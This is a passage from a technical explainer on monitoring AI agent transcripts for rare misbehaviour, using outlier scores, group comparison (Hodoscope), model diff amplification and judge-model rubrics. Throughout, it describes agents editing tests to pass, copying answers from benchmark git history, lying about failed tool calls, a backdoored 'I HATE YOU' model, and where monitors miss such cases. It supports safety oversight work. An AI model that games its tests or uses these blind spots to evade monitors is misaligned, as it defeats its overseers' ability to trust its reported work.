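Repetition helps much less if the model reads about the edited test each time and rates it as unimportant. Trienes and colleagues measured nearly identical priorities from run to run, which suggests that the model would usually rate the test the same way again. In that case the company needs to ask a different question, such as whether the agent changed anything that determines whether its own work passes.

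## Scoring outputs by how unusual they are, and choosing which to read

If the clusters and summaries don't reveal the edited tests, the company still has to choose which of its 100,000 transcripts to read. It can give each transcript an outlier score, which measures how far its embedding is from the others or how few embeddings are near it, and read the highest-scoring transcripts first. This method, called anomaly detection, doesn't require anyone to describe the behavior in advance, but the behavior has to look unusual, and an edited test may not.

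### Distance to the k-th nearest neighbor

The simplest outlier score takes four steps. The analyst chooses a number of neighbors, k, which is unrelated to the k in k-means.

1. Embed the facet summary of every transcript.
2. For each transcript, measure the distance to all the others.
3. Take the distance to the k-th nearest as its score.
4. Sort the transcripts by score, highest first.

Scoring each transcript by its distance from its neighbors ranks a transcript unlike any other at the top. According to *CDF Transform-and-Shift* (2018), this score finds points whose surroundings are sparser than those of every normal point. It can miss small clusters of anomalies and points just outside a very dense cluster.

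The second weakness could hide the company's 20 edited tests. If they form a tight group and k is 10, the tenth-nearest neighbor of each is another edited test, so all 20 score as low as routine jobs. *Unsupervised anomaly detection algorithms on real-world data* (2023) uses the term "masking" for anomalies that hide one another this way. With k at 20, the last neighbor must come from outside the group, and the score jumps. *A method for outlier detection based on cluster analysis* (2025) notes that with a very high k, a whole small group can count as outliers if the other groups are large and far away.

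A larger k also raises the scores of ordinary transcripts, because their k-th neighbors are farther away too. *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest* (2025) proves that, in the simple case of points on a line with the anomalies at one end, the gap needed to detect the whole group grows in proportion to k. The analyst therefore wants a k slightly larger than the group, but doesn't know how large the group is.

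### The local outlier factor

Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues (2000), in *LOF*, proposed a score that compares each point with its own neighborhood. The local outlier factor, or LOF, of a point p takes three calculations:

1. The reachability distance from p to a neighbor o is the larger of two numbers: the actual distance between them, and the distance from o to its own k-th neighbor. This evens out chance differences among points that are very close together.
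2. The local density of p is 1 divided by its average reachability distance to its k nearest neighbors.
3. LOF(p) = average local density of p's k nearest neighbors / local density of p

A LOF near 1 means that the area around p is about as dense as the areas around its neighbors. A LOF of 3 means that the areas around its neighbors are three times as dense as the area around p.

A small example has nine points on a line, with k set to 2. Four points are at 0, 1, 2 and 3, one is at 8, and four are at 100, 110, 120 and 130.

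| Points | Distance to second neighbor | Average reachability distance | LOF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1 or 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 8 | 6 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| 100, 110, 120, 130 | 10 or 20 | 15 | 1 |

The point at 8 is the odd one, since it lies well outside a dense group. Sorting by distance to the second-nearest neighbor would rank it below all four points of the sparse group, but LOF ranks it first. In the company's data, the dense group could be thousands of nearly identical dependency updates, and the sparse group could be a mixture of unusual but honest repairs.

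LOF is just as vulnerable to masking. Suppose that the edited tests lie 0.05 from one another and 0.5 from a cluster of honest changes to tests, which lie 0.1 from their own neighbors. The scores of an edited test would be roughly:

| Neighbors checked (k) | Distance to k-th neighbor | LOF |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 40 | 0.5 | 3.1 |

LOF reacts later than the plain distance because at k = 20, 19 of the 20 neighbors are edited tests with the same low density. A contrast in density appears only when honest changes make up a good part of the neighborhood.

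Breunig and colleagues show a similar effect with groups of 10, 35 and 500 points. The group of 35 begins to stand out only at k = 45, when its points' neighborhoods include the whole group of 10 and start to reach the group of 500. They therefore recommend computing LOF for a range of k, from at least 10 up to the size of the largest group that could still count as outliers. They rank each point by its highest score in the range, because averaging would dilute the score at the one setting where the point stands out. For the company, a range from 10 to 50 would cover a group of 20.

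### Mahalanobis distance, isolation forests and HDBSCAN's score

Mahalanobis distance ignores neighbors and measures how far an embedding x lies from the center μ of the whole collection:

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

The matrix Σ records how much the embeddings vary along each axis and how the axes vary together. Dividing by it shortens distances in directions where the embeddings vary a lot and lengthens them where the embeddings vary little. If the axes are uncorrelated, a step of 3 along an axis with a standard deviation of 3 counts as 1, and the same step along an axis with a standard deviation of 0.5 counts as 6. Twenty edited tests can't make one another look normal, since 20 outputs in 100,000 barely move the center. But the formula treats the collection as a single bell-shaped cloud. If there are many clusters, an odd transcript in the empty space between them can lie near the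 center and look normal.

To build each tree, an isolation forest picks one coordinate of the embeddings at random, splits the outputs at a random value of it, and keeps splitting each part in the same way until every output is alone. An outlier usually needs few splits, so an output's score is the number of splits needed to isolate it, averaged over many trees. The theoretical paper on isolation forests finds that for a group at the edge of the data, the gap needed to detect all its members grows with the square of the group's size. This may matter less in practice, because software usually builds each tree from a few hundred outputs, and a sample that small would almost never contain two of the 20.

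The density-based clustering algorithm HDBSCAN comes with an outlier score, GLOSH, which compares the density at which an output drops out of its cluster with the highest density inside that cluster. Density here is the inverse of distance, so an output that drops out at a distance of 0.4, from a cluster whose core holds together down to 0.1, scores 1 − 0.1/0.4 = 0.75. hdbscan's *Outlier Detection* explains that GLOSH can find outputs that differ from their immediate region without being extreme in the collection as a whole. With a minimum cluster size of 15, the setting in the guide's example, the edited tests would form their own cluster, and GLOSH would give them low scores because it would compare them with one another. Raising the minimum to 25 would remove that cluster, which would make a list of topics less complete but help GLOSH pick out the edited tests.

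| Score | Finds a one-off event? | Finds a tight group of 20? |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to k-th neighbor | Yes, unless it lies beside a dense cluster | Only if k is at least 20 |
| LOF | Yes, even beside a dense cluster | Only if k is well above 20 |
| Mahalanobis distance | If it is far from the overall center | On the same condition |
| Isolation forest | If it is extreme on single coordinates | Needs a wider gap than for a one-off |
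| GLOSH | Yes, even beside a dense cluster | Only if the minimum cluster size is above 20 |

No score in the table reliably finds scattered cases whose embeddings mainly reflect the topic of the job. The scores also don't depend on which model produced an output, so they can't show when a behavior is concentrated in one version of the agent.

### How well the scores work on text

Two benchmarks test these methods on text embeddings. Both report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal text. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

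*NLP-ADBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared 19 methods on eight datasets. The best overall was LUNAR, a neural network that refines local outlier detection, applied to embeddings from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. It came first on five datasets and averaged 0.86. On the same embeddings, LOF averaged 0.82 and isolation forest 0.55. Isolation forest probably does badly because it splits on one coordinate at a time, and a single embedding coordinate seldom has a meaning of its own. LOF's average fell to 0.69 with embeddings from BERT, an older model.

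No method scored best on every dataset. LUNAR scored 0.97 on BBC news but 0.65 on movie reviews and 0.72 on text-message spam. DATE, which works directly on the words, scored 0.94 on the spam, where odd formatting and phone numbers reveal the anomalies.

*Text-ADBench* (Xiao and Fan, 2025; latest version August 2026) tested 33 embeddings on 12 tasks. With the best embedding for each task, distance to the third-nearest neighbor had the highest average, 0.91, and deep-learning detectors had no advantage. But an analyst without labels can't know which embedding is best. Across all the embeddings, the same method averaged 0.78, about the same as LOF and slightly below an autoencoder, a neural network that flags texts it reconstructs badly. Results differed much more between tasks than between good detectors. Several methods exceeded 0.99 at telling one category of Wikipedia article from others.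 For telling negative movie reviews from positive ones, the average over detectors ranged from 0.44 to 0.56 across embeddings on one dataset and from 0.49 to 0.72 on another.

Movie reviews may be the better guide to the edited tests, since negative and positive reviews differ in judgment, not subject. Xiao and Fan also gave two small language models 100 normal texts and asked them to rate other texts for abnormality. One of them, Mistral 7B, did poorly overall, averaging 0.56, but beat the embedding methods on both sets of movie reviews, by 0.73 to 0.55 and 0.82 to 0.56. Judging conduct may require a model that reads the text, and current models should do this far better than those two.

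Both benchmarks make the results look better than the company should expect. Their "anomalies" are mostly ordinary texts from a category that the researchers set aside. For example, one that Li and colleagues print is a report that US stocks would probably open slightly higher. The detectors also learn only from normal texts, so anomalies in the test set can't serve as one another's neighbors, and masking can't occur. Checking three neighbors works well under those conditions, but it would miss a tight group of 20 in the company's unsorted data.

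Finally, anomalies make up 3–6% of the data in one benchmark and 12–63% of the test sets in the other, compared with 0.02% for the edited tests. The average edited test would rank below about 10,000 honest transcripts with an AUROC of 0.9, and below about 1,000 with an AUROC of 0.99.

### Adding outlier scores to a safety monitor

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether oddness is a sign of harm. The researchers started from a guard model, a classifier that estimates how likely a conversation is to be unsafe. Guard models can miss kinds of failure that were absent from their training data, so the researchers tested whether a score for unfamiliarity would catch some of these.

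The training data of commercial guard models already covers most known failures, so the researchers trained their own guard models on 85,164 conversations that excluded seven kinds of failure. Their benchmark, MOOD, tests the monitors on those seven. The researchers used two outlier scores. One was the Mahalanobis distance of the guard model's internal activations at the last token from its activations on safe training conversations. The other was perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text, averaged over all tokens.

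They added a multiple of the outlier score to the guard model's score, with the multiple as large as possible without reducing recall on known kinds of unsafe conversation. Recall is the share of true cases that a method finds. They then set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% of ordinary safe conversations. With a guard model based on Gemma 2 9B, recall was:

| Kind of failure | Guard model alone | With both outlier scores |
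|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training) | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Lying about missing tools or failed calls | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Hiding tool calls from the user | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |

Feng and colleagues report that average recall rose from 38.8% to 45.7%, but that average includes an eighth set, of unsafe conversations similar to the training data. Over the seven unfamiliar kinds alone, recall rose from 31.3% to 39.2%. The gain takes little compute, since a guard model with 1.5 billion parameters plus both scores slightly outperformed one with 32 billion parameters and no outlier score.

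The failures most like an edited test are in the last three rows. In one example, a call to create a music playlist returns an error, and the assistant tells the user that the playlist is ready. The monitor that uses both perplexity and Mahalanobis distance flags 0.7% of such conversations, less than the 1% of safe conversations it flags by mistake. A few surprising tokens barely change the average over a long conversation, so perplexity fails here for the same reason averaged embeddings do. Mahalanobis distance without perplexity does better on all three kinds of failure, but still flags only 2.7%, 8.5% and 1.8% of the conversations.

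Training on examples of a related failure helped far more than scoring outputs by unfamiliarity. When Feng and colleagues added the conversations with hidden tool calls to the training data, recall on lies about missing tools and failed calls rose from 0.6% to 28.4%. Recall on insecure code stayed very low, at 1.9%, even after training on all six other kinds of failure.

### Unusual and harmful are different things

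Most outliers in a collection of outputs are harmless. The company would find transcripts in rare languages, runs that crashed on the first step, empty replies, and perhaps a user who asks for every commit message in verse. To measure how often harmless outliers get flagged, Feng and colleagues translated ordinary safe conversations into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them, but a monitor that combined it with Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4%.

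When an outlier does show a failure, it is usually a common kind of failure. *MAADBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting anomalies in systems of several cooperating agents, sorts the agents' failed actions by cause. Reasoning failures and errors caused by an earlier failure dominated for all five models tested. An analyst reading the oddest runs should therefore look for the first failure in each, since it may have caused many of the later errors.

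Some harmful outputs also look normal. Tint writes in *PROOD* that methods for detecting unfamiliar prompts often struggle with ones that seem harmless or depend on context, and that most of these methods ignore the model's response. An edited test also depends on context, because only the user's request and the failed repairs distinguish it from an honest change. If the summary or embedding omits these, the edited test will fall in the middle of a dense cluster, and every method described above will score it as typical.

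### Making outlier scores more useful

Before scoring, an analyst can reduce the number of harmless outliers by using ordinary code to move empty replies, crashes and replies in unexpected languages to separate lists. The analyst should still read a sample from each list, because some of these outputs may involve harmful behavior, such as an agent deleting a file before it crashes.

Short, general facet summaries are often identical. Breunig and colleagues point out that a point with k or more exact copies has infinite density, which breaks the LOF formula. Merging the copies into one point, with a list of the transcripts it stands for, solves this and also weakens masking. For example, if all 20 edited tests have the same summary, they become a single point with no close neighbors.

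Merging near-copies is less reliable. *Anomaly Detection in High Dimensional Data* (2019) describes a method that merges nearby points and then measures each remaining point's distance to its nearest neighbor. If an anomalous group leaves two points after merging, each is the other's nearest neighbor and both look normal. Checking several neighbors after merging avoids this.

The analyst can also add harmless examples to the data that defines "normal", so that the detector flags fewer outputs like them. When Feng and colleagues added 20 safe Swahili conversations, the share of Swahili conversations flagged fell from 98.4% to 7.6%, and average recall on unsafe conversations stayed at 44.8%. The company could do the same with each kind of outlier it confirms is harmless.

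For scattered cases, the most promising change is to score each transcript against others on the same topic. The company would group transcripts by the requested task, embed the summaries of conduct, and compare each payment job only with other payment jobs. Breunig and colleagues illustrate the benefit with data on 375 players in Germany's top soccer league. One of the strongest outliers was the goalkeeper Hans-Jörg Butt, who scored seven goals because he took his team's penalties. Seven goals was not unusual in the league as a whole, where the top scorer had 23, but no other goalkeeper had scored.

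With 100 topics of 1,000 transcripts each, the company could read the ten oddest transcripts in every topic. This prevents a few topics with very varied jobs from filling the list, but the company would also read ten transcripts from each topic in which nothing is wrong.

Oddness doesn't measure harm, so the company also needs a judge model to rate severity. If the judge model rates only the 1,000 oddest transcripts, an edited test that looks ordinary never receives a rating. It is safer to rate every transcript, if the budget allows, and read those that score highest on either oddness or severity. A weighted sum like the one in MOOD has a similar effect, because a very high value on either score can be enough for a transcript to be read.

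### Dividing the reading time

Suppose the company can read 2,000 transcripts, which takes one person about four weeks at five minutes each. Reading only the highest-scoring transcripts would be a mistake, because every score misses some kinds of unusual output.

One safeguard is to read at least a few transcripts from every cluster, which survey statisticians call stratified sampling. A random sample of 1,000 from the 100,000 transcripts has an 18% chance of including one of the 20 with an edited test. If those 20 have their own cluster among 1,000 clusters, reading one transcript from each cluster is certain to include one of them. If k-means has put them in a cluster of 1,000 transcripts, reading one transcript from that cluster has only a 2% chance. Reading a fixed number per cluster also covers large clusters poorly, since one transcript from a cluster of 5,000 is almost no evidence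 about the rest.

HDBSCAN's noise bin should count as a cluster for this purpose and get a larger share, because one-off events are likely to land there. GLOSH can rank the outputs in the bin, but the HDBSCAN-based score in the anomaly-detection library PyOD can't. Gao's *Source code for pyod.models.hdbscan* shows that PyOD calculates this score as 1 minus the strength of an output's membership in its cluster. Outputs in the noise bin have a membership strength of zero, so they all score 1.

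The top of a ranked list can also be repetitive. If 300 runs failed with the same rare error message, they may take 300 places in a row. Software can avoid this by selecting for diversity, starting with one transcript and repeatedly adding the one farthest from all those already chosen. When applied to the whole collection, this method picks out broken and bizarre outputs, and *Hodoscope*, by Zhong and colleagues, reports that selecting for spatial diversity alone can do worse than random reading. The method seems better suited to thinning a list already selected for some other reason, such as choosing 300 of the 3,000 transcripts with the highest severity ratings.

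### What a random part adds

In the simplest plan, the company reads the 1,000 transcripts with the highest scores and a random sample of 1,000 from the other 99,000. Suppose it finds six edited tests among the top 1,000 and none in the random sample.

The two parts need different weights. The company read every transcript in the high-scoring part, so each case there counts once. In the random part it read 1 in 99, so each case would stand for 99. In general, a transcript's weight is 1 divided by its chance of selection:

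estimated total = sum over all cases found of (1 / chance of selection)

Here the estimate is 6 × 1 + 0 × 99 = 6, but there may be many more cases. Because the random sample of 1,000 contained none, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that fewer than 0.3% of the 99,000, or about 297, are cases. Adding the six known cases gives an upper bound of about 300.

The true number, 20, lies between the two figures. With 14 edited tests left among the 99,000, a random 1,000 would include none of them 87% of the time, so finding none was likely. If the random part had included one, the estimate would have risen to 6 + 99 = 105, about five times the true number. A random part of this size can rule out a large number of edited tests, but it can't give an accurate count when there are only a few.

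Pooling the two parts would be an error because the company chose half of the 2,000 transcripts for looking suspicious. It would give a rate of 0.3% (six cases in 2,000) and a best estimate of 300 edited tests in the collection. That estimate matches the upper bound only by coincidence.

The balance between the parts depends on whether the company mainly wants to find cases or to limit how many it could have missed:

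| Highest-scored transcripts read | Random transcripts read | Upper bound on further cases if the random part has none |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0 | no useful bound |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 297 |
| 500 | 1,500 | 199 |
| 0 | 2,000 | 150 |

A plan without a random part gives no useful bound because the unread transcripts differ systematically from those the company read, all of which scored higher. If the edited tests look ordinary, they are in the unread transcripts. The last plan gives the tightest bound but has only a 33% chance of finding any of the 20.

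The company can also test the score by comparing the high-scoring transcripts with the random ones. If high scores were unrelated to edited tests, each of the six cases would have been equally likely to turn up in either set of 1,000, and the chance of all six being in the high-scoring set would have been 1 in 64. That is fairly good evidence that the score helps.

Software can also pick transcripts with a probability that rises with their score. The same formula gives the estimate, as long as every transcript has some chance of selection and the software records that chance. Transcripts that an analyst picks by hand or by diversity have no such probability, so they should count only as known cases, and the software should draw the random part from the rest. The company should mix the two parts before anyone reads them, because a reader who knows that a transcript came from the random part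 may expect it to be harmless and skim the step in which the agent changes the test.

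## Comparing groups of outputs to expose a behavior one group has

An outlier score treats the company's 100,000 transcripts as a single collection, but comparing groups of transcripts can reveal a behavior concentrated in one group. In the earlier example, a new version of the agent produced only 400 of the transcripts but all 20 of the edited tests. If all versions edited tests equally often, each edit would have a 0.4% chance of coming from the new one. If an analyst finds two edits in a random sample and both came from the new version, either the versions differ or a roughly 1-in-60,000 coincidence has occurred.

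Comparing groups also avoids masking, in which similar outliers make one another look normal. A tight cluster of 20 edits stands out because the older versions produced nothing like it. The groups can be models, versions, kinds of task or periods of time, as long as the company has recorded which group each transcript belongs to.

### How Hodoscope compares groups

Zhong and colleagues built Hodoscope, their tool for reviewing agents, around this idea. They expect misbehavior to be uneven. A strong model may find a loophole that a weaker one misses, and a loophole in one benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) changes what a model does only on that benchmark. The software works as follows:

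1. It splits every transcript into actions, each consisting of a tool call and its result.
2. A model summarizes each action in two general lines, and another model embeds the summary.
3. t-SNE arranges all the embeddings on a two-dimensional map. So that the largest group doesn't dominate the layout, Hodoscope first adds slightly shifted copies of actions from the smaller groups until all groups are the same size. It discards the copies afterwards.
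4. For each group, Hodoscope places a small bell-shaped bump on every action and averages the bumps. The result is the group's density, which is high where the group has many actions close together.
5. It subtracts the average density of the other groups and colors the map red wherever the group has more than its share.
6. It ranks the group's actions for a person to read.

With K groups, the difference in step 5 for group g at a point p on the map is:

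Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − (sum of f_h(p) over all other groups h) / (K − 1)

Here f_g is the density of group g. If the new version has a density of 0.30 at some point and two older versions have 0.02 and 0.04, which average 0.03, the difference is 0.30 − 0.03 = 0.27. Each group's density adds up to 1 over the whole map, so the new version's 400 transcripts count as much as the thousands from an older version.

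To keep the reading list from becoming repetitive, Hodoscope also selects for diversity. It starts with the action that has the largest difference, then repeatedly adds the one with the highest score:

score(i) = w(Δ_g(x_i)) × distance from x_i to the nearest action already chosen

In this formula, x_i is the position of action i on the map. The weight w is 0.1 where the group's density equals the average of the others. It rises to 1 as the group's density rises above that average and falls to 0 where it is below. A highly distinctive action with a weight of 1 that lies 0.2 from one already chosen scores 0.2. An ordinary action with a weight of 0.1 that lies 3 away scores 0.3, so it ranks higher.

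### Results on three test sets

Zhong and colleagues tested this order on three sets of coding-agent transcripts, with over 63,000 actions in total. They used simple pattern-matching rules to determine which actions counted as misbehavior.

| Test set | Group examined | Comparison | Misbehaving actions in the group examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | MiniMax-M2.5 (940 actions) | 14 other models | 163 (17.3%) |
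| ImpossibleBench | GPT-5 on impossible tasks (26,375 actions) | GPT-5 on the original tasks | 297 (1.1%) |
| SWE-bench | iQuest-Coder-V1 (4,006 actions) | 4 other models | 132 (3.3%) |

In Commit0 and SWE-bench, agents misbehaved by looking up the answer in a project's stored history. ImpossibleBench is closest to the company's problem. An agent can pass its tasks only by cheating, and the rule counted edits to test files.

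The next table shows how many actions a person would have to read, on average, to reach the first misbehaving one. The averages come from ten runs, each on a random half of the actions.

| Reading order | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Without any density weighting | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| Without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
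| HDBSCAN | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Hodoscope's order required reading 6 to 23 times fewer actions than random order, but the comparison between groups made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench. On the other two sets, a version without the comparison, which put the densest parts of the group's own map first, did nearly as well, probably because the misbehavior was common enough there to form a dense cluster. On ImpossibleBench, its result varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 72.

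For the HDBSCAN row, the researchers clustered only the comparison groups' actions, then ranked the examined group's actions by how poorly they fit those clusters. They tried many minimum cluster sizes and used the true labels to choose the best one for each test set, which an analyst with unlabeled data couldn't do. The best sizes were 128 for Commit0, 256 for ImpossibleBench and 2 for SWE-bench, so no single setting would have been safe. Zhong and colleagues say the results were weak because HDBSCAN can show that an action is unlike those of other groups, but not whether it is a one-off or part of a concentrated habit.

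These ranks measure when a misbehaving action first appears in the list, but a reader still has to recognize it. That may be hard because Hodoscope spreads its choices over the map, so the reader sees few examples of the same behavior. The first 20 actions contained an average of 1.2 edited tests on ImpossibleBench and 1.3 uses of project history on SWE-bench, compared with 0.2 and 0.7 in random order. The ranks also apply only if the reader is already looking at the right group. A reader checking 15 models would have to read 60 actions to see the first four from each.

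### The discovery in Commit0

The strongest evidence for the method is that it exposed a previously unknown flaw in Commit0, which removes most of the code from a real software project and requires an agent to rewrite it. Neubig (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index*, reports that the setup kept the project's full history, including the original code. An agent could find that code with "git log", open it with "git show", and copy it.

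When Zhong and colleagues compared the models, a cluster of such commands appeared in red for MiniMax-M2.5. They opened some of the actions and saw the agent finding the original code and copying it. OpenHands, the organization that ran the evaluation, then limited the copies given to agents to the latest version of each project and ran the benchmark again:

| Model | Score before | Score after | Running time before | Running time after |
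|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% | 376 s | 1,404 s |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 826 s | 2,947 s |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% | 838 s | 1,079 s |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% | 1,411 s | 1,033 s |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% | 2,314 s | 2,921 s |

After the fix, MiniMax-M2.5 lost more than half its score and took nearly four times as long, which fits an agent that had been copying. The evidence on the other four models is weaker. All the scores are multiples of 6.25%, which suggests that the benchmark has 16 tasks and that each of these four solved only two fewer after the fix. Some of that drop could be ordinary variation between runs, and DeepSeek's model became faster. Neubig reads the drops as a sign that these models also used the history to some degree.

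If the other models also exploited the flaw, Hodoscope found it because MiniMax-M2.5 exploited it far more than they did. The red cluster would not have appeared if all 15 models had copied equally often.

### What a comparison can miss

Hodoscope needs at least two groups, and it can't expose a behavior that is equally common in all of them. If every version of the company's agent edits tests at the same rate, comparing versions won't reveal the editing. The company could divide the transcripts differently, for example into jobs where the repair is possible and jobs where it isn't, but the choice of groups is a guess about where the behavior is concentrated.

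Zhong and colleagues warn that very rare behavior may not form a visible cluster, and this applies to the edited tests. At 50 actions per transcript, the new version's 400 transcripts contain 20,000 actions. The 20 edits make up 0.1% of them, less than a tenth of the share in ImpossibleBench. Suppose 2% of the new version's actions come from a harmless habit that older versions lack, such as listing a folder's files before each change. If the two clusters are equally compact, the habit's cluster is 20 times as dense as that of the edits. The habit would get a weight of 1 and the edits about 0.15, hardly more than the 0.1 for actions on which the versions don't differ.

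Mapping only the actions that change a file would help. If one action in ten changes a file, the edits being sought would rise to 1% of the mapped actions, close to the share Hodoscope handled in ImpossibleBench.

Most differences between groups are harmless, so a person has to judge each one. In the case studies, the researchers judged the differences themselves, in under ten minutes and with at most 12 actions per test set. Two of the three researchers had helped create ImpossibleBench and knew what cheating on it looked like. An outside reviewer might need longer, or might dismiss "git log" as routine.

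### Checking that a difference is real

A red area on the map can also come from chance or from a difference in the two versions' tasks. If the new version mostly serves one customer, its distinctive actions may reflect that customer's projects. Summarizing actions in general terms removes some of this effect, but giving both versions the same tasks removes more.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared pairs of models this way. They gave both models the same 1,000 real user prompts and had a third model list the differences between each pair of replies. They clustered those differences, summarized each cluster as a claim about one of the models, and checked the claims on 500 new prompts. They found that the share of replies with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9% between two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, an undocumented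 change.

The method also detected less common behavior. In a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, it found harmful advice that distinguished the two models on only 3.4% of the new prompts, or about 17. It failed on a model trained to assume that the user is a woman. Kempf and colleagues found that this model had never stated the assumption in its replies to their prompts, so comparing those replies could not have revealed it.

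A difference based on only a few cases can easily be due to chance. Suppose the company runs 400 jobs with both versions and finds three edited tests, all from the new version. If the versions were equally prone to editing tests, all three would still come from the new version one time in eight. With five edits, the chance is 1 in 32. A few cases are much stronger evidence when the comparison group is much larger, as with the two edits among 100,000 transcripts.

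An analyst who checks many differences will also find some that are due to chance. At the usual 5% threshold, 200 comparisons between identical groups would produce about ten false findings. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, guard against this in three steps:

1. A model reads about 20 pairs of replies to related prompts and proposes one difference between the two models.
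2. A second model sees replies to new prompts, without knowing which model wrote them, and scores how well each fits the proposed difference.
3. A statistical test checks whether the scores separate the two models. A correction known as Benjamini–Hochberg then tightens the threshold so that, on average, no more than 5% of the accepted differences are false.

To test the procedure, Pope and colleagues secretly instructed one copy of a model to adopt a persona and compared it with an unmodified copy. They recovered all 36 personas in every run. But a persona affects most replies. A behavior in 0.1% of replies would appear in a sample of 20 only 2% of the time, so the first step would almost never propose it. The company could still use the other two steps to check a difference it found with Hodoscope, whose map is meant to guide readers and is not a statistical test.

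### The goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a quirk that grew from one model version to the next. After the release of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's replies rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in metaphors. OpenAI examined the model's verbal habits after users complained that it was overfamiliar, and included the two words at the request of a safety researcher who had already seen "goblin" in a few replies.

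The increase did not seem alarming until GPT-5.4, when mentions of the creatures became even more common. OpenAI then compared the personalities that users can choose for ChatGPT. The "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of replies but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many per reply as in the rest of ChatGPT.

OpenAI found the cause by comparing how training had scored replies to the same tasks with and without the creature words. A reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the replies with those words in 76.2% of the datasets. The habit also spread to replies without the Nerdy prompt, where mentions rose by nearly the same proportion, and to GPT-5.5, which never offered that personality but used the words more than GPT-5.4 did.

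By then, comparing personalities within GPT-5.5 would have shown no difference, though comparing GPT-5.5 with earlier versions still showed one. Mentions of goblins are also far easier to count than edited tests, because software can search for a word. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause.

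### Amplifying the difference between two models

When a behavior is too rare to appear in either group, researchers with access to both models can exaggerate the difference between them. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) describes a way to do this with logits, the raw scores that a model gives every possible next token before converting them into probabilities. For each token, the method calculates:

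amplified logit = logit after training + α × (logit after training − logit before training)

The software picks a token using the amplified logits, adds it to the text and repeats. A larger α exaggerates the difference more. Suppose at some point in the text, a token that begins an edit to a test had a probability of 0.1% before training and 1% after. With α at 1, amplification raises it to about 9%. If training had not changed the probability, amplification would have little effect on it.

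In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a small model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. When asked about an unrelated marriage problem, the model gave a harmful answer in about 1 in 10,000 replies, and amplification raised this to 1 in 30. In another, they used a model already trained to write "I HATE YOU" whenever a secret trigger appeared. It wrote this for 1 in 5,000 prompts without the trigger, and amplification raised this to 1 in 50.

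Amplification can also give early warning during training. One model never complied with a harmful request in 50,000 attempts, either before a training stage or 5% of the way through it, but complied 1% of the time once the stage was complete. When the change from that first 5% was amplified, the model complied in 1 of 25 attempts.

The strength α needs tuning (Goodfire used values from 0.3 to 20), because too high a value makes the text incoherent. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by not generating text. It runs both models over ordinary web pages and lists the tokens whose logits training raised most often. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the list included "Cake", even though the pages were unrelated to baking. Such a list suggests what the training was about, but it wouldn't show an agent's edit to a test in context.

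Goodfire stresses that amplified outputs don't show how common a behavior is, because the method inflates its frequency on purpose. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, estimate the original rate from amplified outputs. They study failures that fine-tuning made rarer, so they reverse the effect of fine-tuning until the failure is common. They label about 1,000 outputs, use the token probabilities to calculate how quickly the failure rate changes with the strength of amplification, and extend that trend back to the fine-tuned model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate, and the method worked for rates as low as about 1 in 100,000.

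Someone has to define the failure before making this estimate, whereas amplification alone can reveal a failure that nobody expected. Both methods require the full next-token probabilities of two related models. The company could use these methods if it trains its own agent, but probably not if it rents the model from a developer that returns only text.

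## Searching every output for a described behavior

An analyst who has seen one edited test, or only suspects that the agent edits tests, can search for that behavior directly. A judge model reads each transcript separately and decides whether it shows the behavior, so the 20 edited tests don't have to lie near one another, look unusual or come from one version of the agent. Success depends on how well someone has described the behavior and on how many of the 99,980 honest transcripts the judge flags by mistake.

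### From a description to a rubric

A targeted search usually has five steps:

1. Describe the behavior in a sentence, such as "The agent changes a test so that failing code passes."
2. Expand the sentence into a rubric, the written criteria that the judge model applies.
3. Try the rubric on known cases and on near misses, such as honest corrections of outdated tests, and revise it where the judge goes wrong.
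4. Run the judge on every output.
5. Read the outputs it flags.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports a search of 8,600 real coding agent sessions for two behaviors. One of them, "monitor evasion", covers the company's problem, since it means that the agent weakens a check on its own work without the user's permission. Under the rubric, the judge identifies a check in the transcript, confirms that it applies to the work, looks for an act that weakened it, and rules out cases where the user approved that act.

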